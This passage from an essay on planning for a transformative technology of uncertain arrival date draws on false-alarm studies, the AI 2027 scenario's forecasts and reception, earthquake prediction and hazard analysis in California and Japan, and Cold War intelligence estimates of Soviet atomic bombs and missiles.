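Research on weather warnings gives some idea of the harm that could do. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). After allowing for other differences, they estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

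Their evidence is about outcomes, so it carries more weight than a survey of what people say they would do. But they did not observe the victims deciding to ignore a warning, and areas with many false alarms could differ in other ways that make tornadoes more dangerous.

Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found much less damage to trust. They surveyed coastal residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996, Bertha and Fran. Officials had called for evacuation before each storm, but both came ashore in North Carolina. The first unnecessary evacuation had little effect on whether people left before the second storm. Residents relied on considerations and sources of information besides the official order.

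These findings are compatible. Residents of the Carolinas had experienced one recent false alarm and could follow the next hurricane on television for days. People in places with many false tornado warnings had learned from years of them and usually had only minutes to respond. One predicted date that passes without the event may do a planner little harm if the reasons for it are easy to see, but a series of them from a source that outsiders cannot check is more dangerous. Long-range technology planning partly resembles both cases, because predicted dates come up infrequently but few people can judge the evidence.

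LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested a possible remedy in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants in a simulation had to decide each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a larger penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. They received a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low false alarm rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved decisions and made people more willing to follow the advice.

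The participants saw many nights and lost only experimental money, so people's trust in a ministry could respond differently. The result still favours announcing "a 19% chance by year 8, and we want to be ready by then" over announcing arrival by year 8. Publishing the probability has no downside, whereas choosing a later planning date only to avoid false alarms would increase the risk of being unready.

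### The case of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and by the end of the year they far exceed human abilities. On its website, the authors called the story their best guess at what such a future might look like, and compared the difficulty of writing it to that of predicting how a third world war would go. The story therefore mixed scenario and prediction, which made it easy to misread.

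The median dates behind AI 2027 differed from one another and from the year in its title. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A year in a title gives readers no reason to consider that the most likely year (the mode) may differ from the median.

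Kevin Roose reported on the project in *The New York Times* on the day it came out, and Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it. A less striking story might not have reached him. But as Kokotajlo's median moved towards 2030, some coverage treated the change as a retreat. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The authors responded with a comparison of their old and new forecasts.

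In February 2026 they also graded the story's account of 2025. On numerical measures, they estimated that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story, and they judged most of its other descriptions to be on schedule. If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, events that it places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. A planner who had prepared on the story's schedule would then be ready about a year and a half early. With a cost ratio of 3:1, that would cost as much as being half a year late.

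That grading is useful because the authors had made claims specific enough to check. But they chose the measures and graded their own work, and the first months of the story were the easiest to get right. Stretching the later months by the same factor is also doubtful, since in the story AI speeds up its own development. A small early delay could therefore grow, or faster progress later could make up for it.

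*AI 2027* shows that people may read a scenario as a prediction even when it is labelled a scenario and its supporting material explains the date. It cannot show whether the attention an early date attracts is worth any loss of trust, because there was no second version of the story with 2032 in the title. Its date had also not passed by October 2026. The authors had by then faced criticism for changing their forecasts, which is different from losing trust after a false alarm.

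If the technology has not arrived even by the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence about which forecasters were better. Suppose one forecaster had given a 40% chance of arrival by then and another 5%. Arrival would favour the first by odds of 8 to 1, but non-arrival would favour the second by only about 1.6 to 1, because both thought it the more likely outcome.

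## What earthquake preparedness shows, and where the comparison fails

Planners in California and Japan now prepare for large earthquakes without knowing when they will come. In the 1970s and 1980s, authorities in both places backed predictions of particular earthquakes. One of those earthquakes came more than eleven years after the predicted deadline, and the other has still not come.

### The Parkfield and Tokai predictions

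Parkfield is a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) used this pattern to predict the next earthquake for January 1988, with a 95% range of about five years either side, so they expected it before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first prediction that the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved. Scientists filled the area with instruments, but the earthquake did not come until 28 September 2004.

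The forecasters' average was reasonable, but their range was far too narrow. The 1934 earthquake had come about ten years early, so Bakun and Lindh treated it as an exception and left it out. Their model allowed for an occasional early earthquake but not for a late one. With 1934 included, the intervals vary from 12 to 32 years. A standard 95% range based on those five intervals runs from just after the 1966 earthquake to about 2010. That range includes the date of the next earthquake, though it is too wide to be much help in choosing a date.

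Even under its own assumptions, the prediction had failed before 1993. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) points out that part of the predicted range lay before 1985, a period already known to have passed without an earthquake. A range that allowed for this would have ended in October 1991.

The 2004 earthquake did not vindicate the method either. Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the earthquake differed in character from the predicted one and that chance alone could explain it. If earthquakes came at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of at least one between 1985 and 2004 would be 58%.

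The instruments were still running in 2004 and recorded the Parkfield earthquake in unprecedented detail. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious warning signs in the data. They concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible, and recommended improving forecasts of where and how strongly the ground will shake.

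Japan went further and wrote prediction into law. In the mid-1970s, some seismologists argued from the timing of past earthquakes that one of magnitude 8 was imminent in the Tokai region, south-west of Tokyo, and in 1978 parliament passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act. As the seismologist Robert Geller describes the plan, the Japan Meteorological Agency would watch for precursors, and if it found one, the prime minister would announce that the earthquake would strike within three days.

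No prime minister ever gave that alarm. Destructive earthquakes struck elsewhere, around Kobe in 1995, off the north-east coast in 2011 and in Kumamoto in 2016. In 2017 a government panel concluded that nobody could predict earthquakes with high certainty. The panel called for a review of the measures that assumed such predictions were possible (The Japan Times, 2017).

The law had also provided national subsidies for protective facilities, which did not depend on an alarm. Government Technology describes how Shizuoka, the prefecture most exposed to the expected earthquake, became the most "quake-ready" in Japan, although residents showed signs of complacency after 44 years of waiting. A strengthened school protects its pupils even if the three days' notice that an evacuation plan relies on never comes.

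### Planning by the chance of strong shaking

Engineers now use probabilistic seismic hazard analysis to estimate how often shaking at a particular place will exceed a given strength. They list the faults that could affect the place and estimate how often each produces earthquakes of various sizes. For each fault and size, they estimate the chance that such an earthquake would shake the place harder than the given strength. They multiply that chance by the yearly rate of such earthquakes, then add the results to get the yearly rate of shaking above that strength.

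Suppose one fault near a building site produces a large earthquake every 200 years on average, with a 5% chance each time of exceeding the chosen level. Another produces one every 2,000 years, with a 30% chance. The yearly rate of excessive shaking is

(1/200 × 0.05) + (1/2,000 × 0.30) = 0.0004

Engineers repeat this calculation for weaker and stronger shaking and plot the results as a curve. Code writers choose how large a chance to accept, and the curve gives the strength of shaking that a building must be designed for.

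American codes have commonly started from shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. If the yearly rate λ is constant, the chance of no such shaking in 50 years is e^(−50λ). Setting this equal to 0.98 gives

λ = −ln(0.98) / 50 ≈ 0.000404

The return period, 1/λ, is about 2,475 years, but this is only an average interval. A building finished the day after such shaking still faces a 2% chance of it over its first 50 years, and there is a 37% chance that 2,475 years will pass without any.

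A rate of 0.04% a year is far lower than the 1% in Nordhaus's example of a building code. Guarding against something so rare can be worthwhile because a collapse kills people and strength is fairly cheap to add while a building is being designed. Codes also allow considerable damage, as long as the occupants survive.

### Official probabilities for California and Japan

The US Geological Survey's *What is the probability that an earthquake will occur* gives the chance of at least one earthquake of a given size within 30 years.

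| Region | Magnitude 6.7 | Magnitude 7 | Magnitude 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 60% | 46% | 31% |
| San Francisco Bay | 72% | 51% | 20% |

San Francisco is more likely to have a damaging earthquake, while Los Angeles is more likely to have a very large one, so which city has the more urgent problem depends on the size of earthquake planners fear most. A newer USGS study raises San Francisco's 30-year probability of a major earthquake from 72% to 74%, according to ABC7 News' *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*, because stress has kept building in the faults since the last assessment.

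New theory can change earthquake forecasts more than the passage of time does. When seismologists allowed for earthquakes that rupture several faults at once, USGS raised its estimate of the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in California within 30 years from 4.7% to 7%, and lowered the expected rate of earthquakes of around magnitude 6.7 by about 30%.

Japan's figures are much less certain. The Nankai Trough, off the Pacific coast, is one of the most thoroughly studied plate boundaries in the world, and its last great earthquakes came in 1944 and 1946. In September 2025 the government's Earthquake Research Committee replaced its single estimate, about an 80% chance of another within 30 years, with two estimates from different models. The table gives both estimates for several periods starting in January 2025, taken from the committee's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）* (2025).

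| Period | Dates of past earthquakes and land uplift | Dates only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Almost 0% to 40% | 0.07% to 9% |
| 20 years | 20% to 80% | 6% to 30% |
| 30 years | 60% to 90% or more | 20% to 50% |
| 50 years | 90% or more | 60% to 90% |

In both models, strain builds up steadily, with random disturbances, until the fault slips. The dates-only model uses the six great earthquakes since 1361, which came 117 years apart on average. The other model adds measurements of how far three of them raised the land at a port in Kochi. It assumes that a larger slip releases more strain and is therefore followed by a longer wait. The slip in 1946 was relatively small, which suggests that the next earthquake will come sooner.

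The committee found no scientific reason to prefer either model. Each range is a 70% interval, so the true figure could lie outside it even if the model is right. The committee's chairman, Naoshi Hirata, told reporters that the earthquake might come within a year or be more than 30 years away, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025).

Local officials did not welcome the change. Tokyo Weekender quotes the mayor of Shizuoka city calling the two figures "extremely confusing". But both figures put the earthquake in the highest of Japan's three risk ranks, which covers probabilities of 26% or more within 30 years, so the disagreement need not affect whether a town prepares. The committee recommends that officials show the public the rank and, if they need a number, stress the higher estimate, on the principle of acting when in doubt. Showing the rank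 is better, because stressing the higher estimate builds caution into the forecast.

Geller argued in The Japan Times (2017) that the 30-year forecasts rest on a false model of regularly repeating earthquakes, have repeatedly been wrong, and are too vague to use. The committee admits that it failed to properly assess the possibility of an earthquake like that of 2011. Geller's criticism is a good reason not to neglect regions with low official figures, but a weak reason to ignore the Nankai Trough, where great earthquakes have recurred for more than 1,300 years.

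In July 2025, Japan's government set a target of cutting the worst-case death toll from a Nankai Trough earthquake, estimated at 298,000, by 80% within ten years, according to JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025). That toll assumes an earthquake of the largest possible class, which the committee thinks is at least ten times rarer than the usual great earthquakes. Multiplying 298,000 deaths by the headline probability therefore greatly overstates the expected loss. Planners for a new technology can make the same mistake by multiplying the harm from the worst kind of arrival by the chance of any arrival.

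### The ShakeOut scenario

A hazard curve shows how often a building will shake, but not what happens to a region when its roads, water and power fail together. Seismologists write scenarios to study those combined failures. In *The ShakeOut Scenario*, Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues (2008) worked out the effects of a hypothetical magnitude 7.8 earthquake in southern California at 10 a.m. on 13 November 2008, a date taken from a planned emergency drill.

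The team chose the southern San Andreas fault because it was the most likely source of a very large earthquake in California. It had produced earthquakes of about this size every 150 years on average, and part of it had not ruptured for more than 300 years. Other nearby faults could also produce very large earthquakes, but only thousands of years apart. The San Andreas itself could produce a larger one, but the team wanted an event that was severe enough to be a catastrophe and likely enough to happen within a lifetime.

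In the scenario, 300 km of the fault ruptures, starting at the southern end. The ground along the fault slips by an average of 2 to 7 metres, depending on how much strain has built up since the last earthquake there. Four teams independently simulated the shaking. Engineers fed the results into a federal loss-estimation program and combined its output with 13 special studies and the judgement of six expert panels. The panels included people who ran the water and power systems, and they heard which other systems had already failed before they estimated the damage to their own. Social scientists then estimated casualties, lost business and disruption to the ports.

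The result was about 1,800 deaths, roughly half of them from fires, and 50,000 injuries needing emergency care. The economic loss was $213 billion, including $113 billion in property damage and $96 billion in interrupted business. Some places could be without tap water for six months. The lack of water alone would cost businesses $50 billion and make the fires harder to put out. At Cajon Pass, where pipelines, power lines and an interstate highway cross the fault close together, crews could not repair the pipelines until others had reopened the road.

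Some of these numbers are little more than informed choices. The scenario includes the collapse of five steel high-rises because engineers thought some such collapses were credible, though nobody had identified particular buildings likely to collapse. The fire losses are the lowest of the available estimates. Jones and colleagues warn against using the scenario to change building codes or to judge whether a measure is worth its cost, since it covers only one of thousands of possible earthquakes. They did not need to predict this particular earthquake, because many of the weaknesses they found would matter in others.

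The scenario's most direct result was the drill, which the Natural Hazards Center's *Shakeout Scenario Supplementary Reports* calls California's largest. In 2015, Los Angeles passed laws requiring owners to strengthen two types of vulnerable building. Lucy Jones, the scenario's lead author, had advised the mayor, so her work on ShakeOut probably had some influence on the laws. But the city had known about such buildings for decades.

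### Whether preparation pays

Jones and colleagues say their estimates would have been higher without earlier retrofitting. For example, California had spent 20 years strengthening its highway bridges, and Jones and colleagues expected none of them to collapse completely. But they did not model the same earthquake without the retrofits, so their work cannot show how much the state saved.

Benefit-cost studies by the National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit, have found that protection against natural hazards saves several times its cost on average. These savings are estimates based largely on models of future disasters, and they include a money value for deaths and injuries avoided. The average covers very different measures and places, so it cannot show whether a particular retrofit is worthwhile.

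To decide whether strengthening a building is worth the money, its owner needs to know the yearly chance of strong shaking and the damage the work would prevent, but doesn't need to know when an earthquake will happen. Suppose the work costs $100,000 and would prevent $2 million of damage in strong shaking. If such shaking has a 1% chance each year, the work prevents an expected $20,000 of damage a year and covers its cost in five years. If the chance is 0.04%, the work prevents an expected $800 a year, or $40,000 over 50 years, and is not worth doing to save money alone.

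Short-term public warnings are harder to justify. On 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory that a Nankai Trough megaquake had become more likely than usual. The agency asked people to check their preparations and be ready to leave, but did not order a general evacuation. Some towns closed their beaches, railways slowed trains, and travellers cancelled trips at the height of the summer holidays. The advisory ended after a week without a megaquake.

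According to China Daily (2025), the official 30-year probability was then 70–80%, which implies roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance in an ordinary week. If an advisory means that the chance has risen to one in 200, then 199 out of 200 such advisories will pass without a megaquake, and a precaution is worth taking only if it would prevent a loss of more than 200 times its cost. Checking the emergency supplies easily passes that test. Closing a resort for a week may not, especially if visitors could reach high ground quickly.

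The 2024 advisory was still more honest than the alarm planned in 1978, because the agency said only that the risk had risen, not that the earthquake was coming. But experiments on false alarms give reason to worry about how people will respond after several such advisories.

### Where the comparison with technology holds

Planning for a transformative technology is like planning for an earthquake. Neither planner knows the date, both may need many years to prepare, and both can greatly reduce the harm by starting before the need is obvious. Japan's ten-year programme closely parallels the running example, in which the technology has a 19% chance of arriving before the planner is ready. Under the two Nankai models, the chance that the earthquake comes before the programme ends could be anywhere from almost nothing to 40%, and neither figure is a reason to delay.

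Parkfield is also a useful parallel because its instruments outlasted the prediction that led to them. Other preparations can do the same if planners choose ones that will still work even when the predicted date is wrong, and keep funding them after it passes.

### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is that earthquakes recur, while a technology arrives for the first time only once. Seismologists can count past earthquakes, date older ones from traces in the ground, and measure the strain building up today. In the running example, the 10% chance of arrival within 5 years could come only from somebody's judgement. The history of other technologies might help, but forecasters would disagree about which ones to include.

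Seismologists have centuries of records of Nankai earthquakes, yet their models give 30-year probabilities ranging from 20% to more than 90%. Someone who gives a single precise probability for an unprecedented technology is claiming more certainty than seismologists have about one of the best-studied faults in the world.

A rough probability may still be enough to decide whether to prepare. In the running example, the chance of arrival within 30 years is 65%, well inside Japan's highest risk rank, and it would still be in that rank if the true chance were half that. A rough probability is less useful when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the point where preparation becomes worthwhile.

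Time without an event also has different implications for earthquakes and technologies. Strain in a fault builds up until the next earthquake, so Japan's committee raises many of its probabilities as the years pass. Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026) reports a rise from about 80% to about 90% for one part of the coast off Hokkaido. Twenty years of work on a technology may likewise have brought it closer, but may also show that the method does not work. Nobody can call a technology overdue the way seismologists sometimes do with an earthquake, and Parkfield shows that even seismologists should be careful with the idea.

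Engineers also know roughly what an earthquake will do, so they can test a wall or a bridge against shaking. Even so, after the Northridge earthquake of 1994, inspectors found cracks in the joints of steel-framed buildings, a type that engineers had trusted. Planners for a new technology may not know which harm to defend against, so money spent early is more likely to go on the wrong defence. The parts of a programme that are less specific to one harm are therefore the best ones to do first.

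The comparison fails most seriously because people can influence when a technology arrives, but not when an earthquake strikes. A race to build a technology can hasten its arrival, and governments can agree to slow it down. The comparison therefore supports measures such as replacing vulnerable equipment or training emergency staff, but not a crash programme to build the technology.

Finally, no rival gains by causing an earthquake. More than 300 people contributed to ShakeOut, and the team could safely publish a detailed account of where southern California's water, power and transport would fail. After a real earthquake, Arizona and Nevada would send help. A government that published a similar account of its weaknesses against a new weapon would help its enemies, and it could not count on its neighbours for support. It might not even know that the weapon existed.

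Planners for technology can therefore choose measures as earthquake engineers do, by hazard and loss rather than by date. They cannot copy a numerical standard such as a 2% chance in 50 years, because nobody can measure the hazard well enough to apply it, so they have to check each measure against a range of probabilities. Suppose a planner thinks the yearly chance of arrival is between 0.5% and 4%. By the hazard-rate rule, a defence is worth having anywhere in that range if it would prevent a loss of more than 200 times its yearly cost, and nowhere in the range if it would prevent a loss of less than 25 times its yearly cost. The forecasters' disagreement affects the decision only for defences between those two limits.

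## Historical cases: the atomic bomb, the missile gap and molecular manufacturing

The atomic bomb arrived in 1945 partly because people feared that somebody else would build it first. American planners then expected the first Soviet atomic bomb too late and a large force of Soviet long-range missiles too early. In the 2000s, a small group that wanted governments to prepare for molecular manufacturing predicted that it would arrive by dates that have now passed. The forecasts and the preparations should be judged separately, because some useful preparations rested on poor forecasts.

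### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. They thought it almost certain that scientists would soon set off a nuclear chain reaction in a large mass of uranium. They wrote that this might also lead to extremely powerful bombs, though that was much less certain. They also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

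*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that Szilard did not and could not write that a bomb would be ready to test in six years. The point supports an argument about AI, but it is correct. Roosevelt had a claim about what could happen and some evidence that a rival was interested, but neither an early date nor a likely one.

His government began in 1940 with $6,000 for experiments with uranium and graphite. It committed to a full-scale project only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the chain reaction in December 1942, and the first test followed in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion. This was a staged plan, although the later stages produced the weapon itself rather than a defence against it.

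Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 its authorities decided against an industrial effort to build one, and its physicists still had no self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg that made it fairly clear Germany was not close. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project after learning that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed on the project, which had begun as a hedge against Germany and now had other purposes.

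The decision to prepare still looks reasonable given what people knew at the time. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium, and the only defence anyone could suggest was having a bomb too. The loss from a German bomb would also have come all at once. Even a 5% chance of one would have justified a large effort.

But the effort also created the technology and helped the next rival. The Soviet Union learned from what the Americans published after the war, from spies, and from knowing that a bomb would work. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, says that intelligence on the American project saved the Soviets a year or two. The race models had suggested that building first gives weak protection against early arrival. In this case, building first guarded against Germany, which turned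 out not to be racing, and helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner.

### An early date that was still too late

In 1946, American intelligence started estimating when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which had to combine the work of all the American intelligence services.

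| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the CIA's most probable date and about ten months before its earliest one. The CIA had repeated both dates five days before the test. On 20 September, after the Air Force had collected fallout from the explosion, the agency produced another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

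The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Harry Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible". Someone who prepared for that date would have been ten months late, instead of almost four years late if they had prepared for the most probable date. Using the earliest date would have helped a great deal, but the Soviet Union had a bomb even before then.

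The analysts had based their dates on the American project, the only one they knew in detail. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor. The United States had reached that stage in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". This assumed, without proof, that a second country could not move faster than the first, even with help from spies and captured German specialists. The Soviets tested a bomb about four months before the supposed limit.

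The office also thought a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back. It gave prewar geological surveys more weight than evidence that pointed the other way. From early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

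The analysts noticed that this implied a programme too large for the known Soviet uranium reserves. They concluded that the programme was going badly, rather than suspecting that they had underestimated the reserves. The Soviets had been mining uranium in the Urals since at least 1946. Steury reports two explanations for the mistake. One is arrogance, and the other is that most of the analysts were scientists, who may have trusted geological measurements more than agents' reports.

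These dates were late even though the analysts had tried to be cautious. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained in a cover note to the July 1949 estimate that military planners also used it and put "a premium on being safe". The estimate therefore assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Arneson mentioned signs that they had completed a plant for extracting plutonium, but warned that analysts might have misread them. He had not heard even a rumour of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor. He wrote that if the Soviets were using only heavy water, they could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951, but they were in fact using graphite.

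The analysts had allowed for fast work but not for errors in their own estimates of Soviet materials. If they had given a 20% chance that the uranium figures were badly wrong, and in that case a 50% chance of a bomb by the end of 1949, that possibility alone would have made a bomb by then 10% likely. If being late was nine times as bad as being early, the newsvendor rule would then have moved the planning date from mid-1950 to the end of 1949 or earlier. Using an "earliest possible date" is dangerous because the planner gives no probability to anything before it.

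British intelligence, which also based its estimate mainly on the shortage of uranium, forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, two and a half years before the CIA's most probable date. On 1 August 1949, a newspaper report headlined *Russia Cannot Make Atomic Bombs Until 1952, Is Claim* quoted the science correspondent of *The New York Times*, who thought the world had "a few precious years" to reach an understanding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four weeks later.

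### The network that was ready in time

One American preparation did not depend on the CIA's dates. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting foreign nuclear tests. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had wanted such a system to prevent an "atomic Pearl Harbor". According to Burr, an interim network was working routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the first Soviet test and about four years before the date the CIA had considered most probable.

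On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles on its filters. The Air Force sent more flights and warned the British, who found further traces. A contractor and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed the samples separately, while the Navy examined rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. They agreed that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in late August. Truman announced the test on 23 September. This probably astonished the Soviet leaders, who had wanted to keep it secret and did not know that anyone could detect a test from so far away.

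If the Air Force had timed its detection network for 1953, the United States might have believed for years longer that it alone had the bomb. The network cost far less than the weapons that both countries were building, and it would have been useful whenever the test came. Although the planned system of seismic and acoustic stations was not yet in place, having an incomplete network early was more useful than waiting for a complete one.

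The alert of 3 September was the network's 112th, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The Air Force still investigated it, presumably because trained staff checked each alert in private and nobody had to evacuate a city. A planner who expects many false alarms can reduce the harm they cause by first responding to each warning with a test that requires little effort and causes little disruption.

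### What followed from the surprise

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". He was comparing the Soviet test with the earliest date in the estimate. The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, mid-1953, and one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Forecasters who give an earliest date and a most probable date, without probabilities, can defend themselves with whichever turns out to be closer. The CIA nevertheless abolished the office responsible for the estimate in late 1950, and Steury says critics cited this failure more than any other.

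The surprise also affected decisions beyond the CIA. Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68* lists the Soviet bomb among Truman's worries when he met his advisers on 31 January 1950 to discuss the hydrogen bomb, which he decided to pursue. The Soviet bomb was also one reason for a plan to greatly expand American forces. It made Stalin bolder, and he supported North Korea's plan to invade the South.

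Yet the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not begin producing them in quantity until 1953. The threat of a large nuclear attack therefore arrived much closer to the CIA's most probable date than the first test did. Diplomats, however, had to deal with a Soviet bomb from 23 September 1949, when the end of the American monopoly became public. The CIA had estimated the date of the first bomb, but officials needed separate dates for its political and military effects.

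### A critical date or an age of peril

After the test, American officials tried to work out when the danger of a Soviet attack would become severe. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, contains the CIA's new estimates of the Soviet stockpile, which rise from 10–20 bombs in mid-1950 to 70–135 in mid-1953 and 200 in mid-1954. The paper assumes that 40% to 60% of the bombs would reach their targets, so 200 would be enough to land about 100 on the United States and damage it seriously. It calls the date of the 200th bomb critical "for planning purposes". Officials came to call 1954 the "year of maximum danger".

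The National Security Council treated 1954 as a planning date, not as a prediction of war. It chose a level of harm, estimated when the Soviets could inflict it, and asked for defences by then. The reasoning was that the Kremlin "might be tempted" to attack once it thought a surprise blow would decide a war. The council also expected that stronger American forces could delay when such a blow looked worthwhile. The critical date therefore depended partly on what the United States did, and officials should have expected to revise it as they built up their forces.

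The paper's method was better than the CIA's earlier one in some ways. It gave ranges for the stockpile and warned that they might be too low if there were undiscovered Soviet plants, or too high if the Soviets had operating difficulties. The weaker part of the method was inferring a year of danger from the number of bombs. A country with 190 bombs is not much less dangerous than one with 200, and a Soviet leader might have attacked with fewer bombs or never attacked at all.

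Eisenhower objected to the whole approach after he became president in 1953. In his *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security* that May (Eisenhower, 1953), he rejected the theory that planners could point to "a D-day of desperate danger" and gear everything to it. He argued that this was "an age of peril" in which the danger had no particular date, so the country needed a defence that it could afford for a long and indefinite period.

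Eisenhower also had a financial reason. Under the plans he inherited, spending would peak in 1954 and 1955, just as scheduled tax cuts reduced revenue. The budget for the coming year was $78.6 billion, with a deficit of $9.9 billion, and earlier commitments of $81 billion were still unpaid. His administration cut the request for new appropriations by about $8.5 billion. He thought high debt and permanent economic controls could weaken the United States in the way the Soviets wanted.

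Technical change strengthened his case. He claimed that three aircraft with modern weapons could nearly match the destructive power of the 2,700 that had supported the Allied breakout from Normandy nine years earlier. Equipment bought in a hurry for 1954 might be of little use in 1960, and a planner should count that as a cost of preparing early.

Preparing for a single critical year can be a mistake if the other years together carry more risk. Suppose the chance of attack is 5% in the critical year and 1% in each of the other nine years of a decade. Those nine years together carry a risk of about 9%, nearly twice that of the critical year, so building a force that peaks in the critical year and then declines would neglect most of the danger. If the critical year carried a 30% risk, concentrating on it would make sense. Supporters of a date therefore need evidence that the annual risk rises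 sharply at that time and falls again afterwards. *NSC 68* supports the rise but gives little reason to expect a fall.

The steady effort was still large. According to the National Park Service, Eisenhower accepted the basic view of the Soviet threat in *NSC 68*, and spending on American forces settled at about $34–38 billion a year after the Korean War. He also had a political interest in presenting his predecessor's plans as wasteful. The Korean War began two months after officials finished the paper and did at least as much as the paper to raise spending, so nobody can isolate how much the critical date added to spending.

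The Soviet Union did not attack in 1954, which is equally consistent with the danger having been exaggerated and with American forces having deterred an attack. According to a 1953 policy text reproduced by Alpha History, a deliberate Soviet general war was unlikely through mid-1955, a period that included the critical date, partly because the United States could retaliate. So even the people who were less alarmed thought the preparations mattered.

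### The missile gap

Eisenhower's policy became much harder to defend in October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit with a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype missiles ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In August 1958, it estimated that they had the technical and industrial capacity to have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The United States expected to have far fewer by then, and people called the difference the missile gap.

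The larger numbers were estimates of what Soviet industry could build if its leaders ordered a very rapid build-up, but people in the public debate readily treated them as forecasts. Soviet boasts encouraged this, and secrecy made the boasts hard to check. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election.

In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts whom Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence, warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, roughly half of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the programme but sped up some missile work and the dispersal of bombers to more airfields.

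His restraint hurt him politically. Time's *The Presidency Crossfire* reports that the columnist Joseph Alsop called his concern for balanced budgets an "obsession" and a "mania", while Walter Lippmann likened him to a tired old man. Critics can easily attack a leader who prepares less than the early case requires, because nobody yet knows that the early case is wrong.

By September 1961, American analysts had used photographs from the first spy satellites to reduce their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now usually put the number in operation at about four. The 1958 figure of 500 was thus at least 20 times too high, and the missile gap favoured the United States.

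It is hard to say how much of the American build-up came from this error. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, yet the administration expanded the force, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Rivalry between the armed services, pressure from Congress and the wish for a secure deterrent all contributed. A correct estimate in 1958 would not have saved all the money, because the United States was already developing several kinds of missile.

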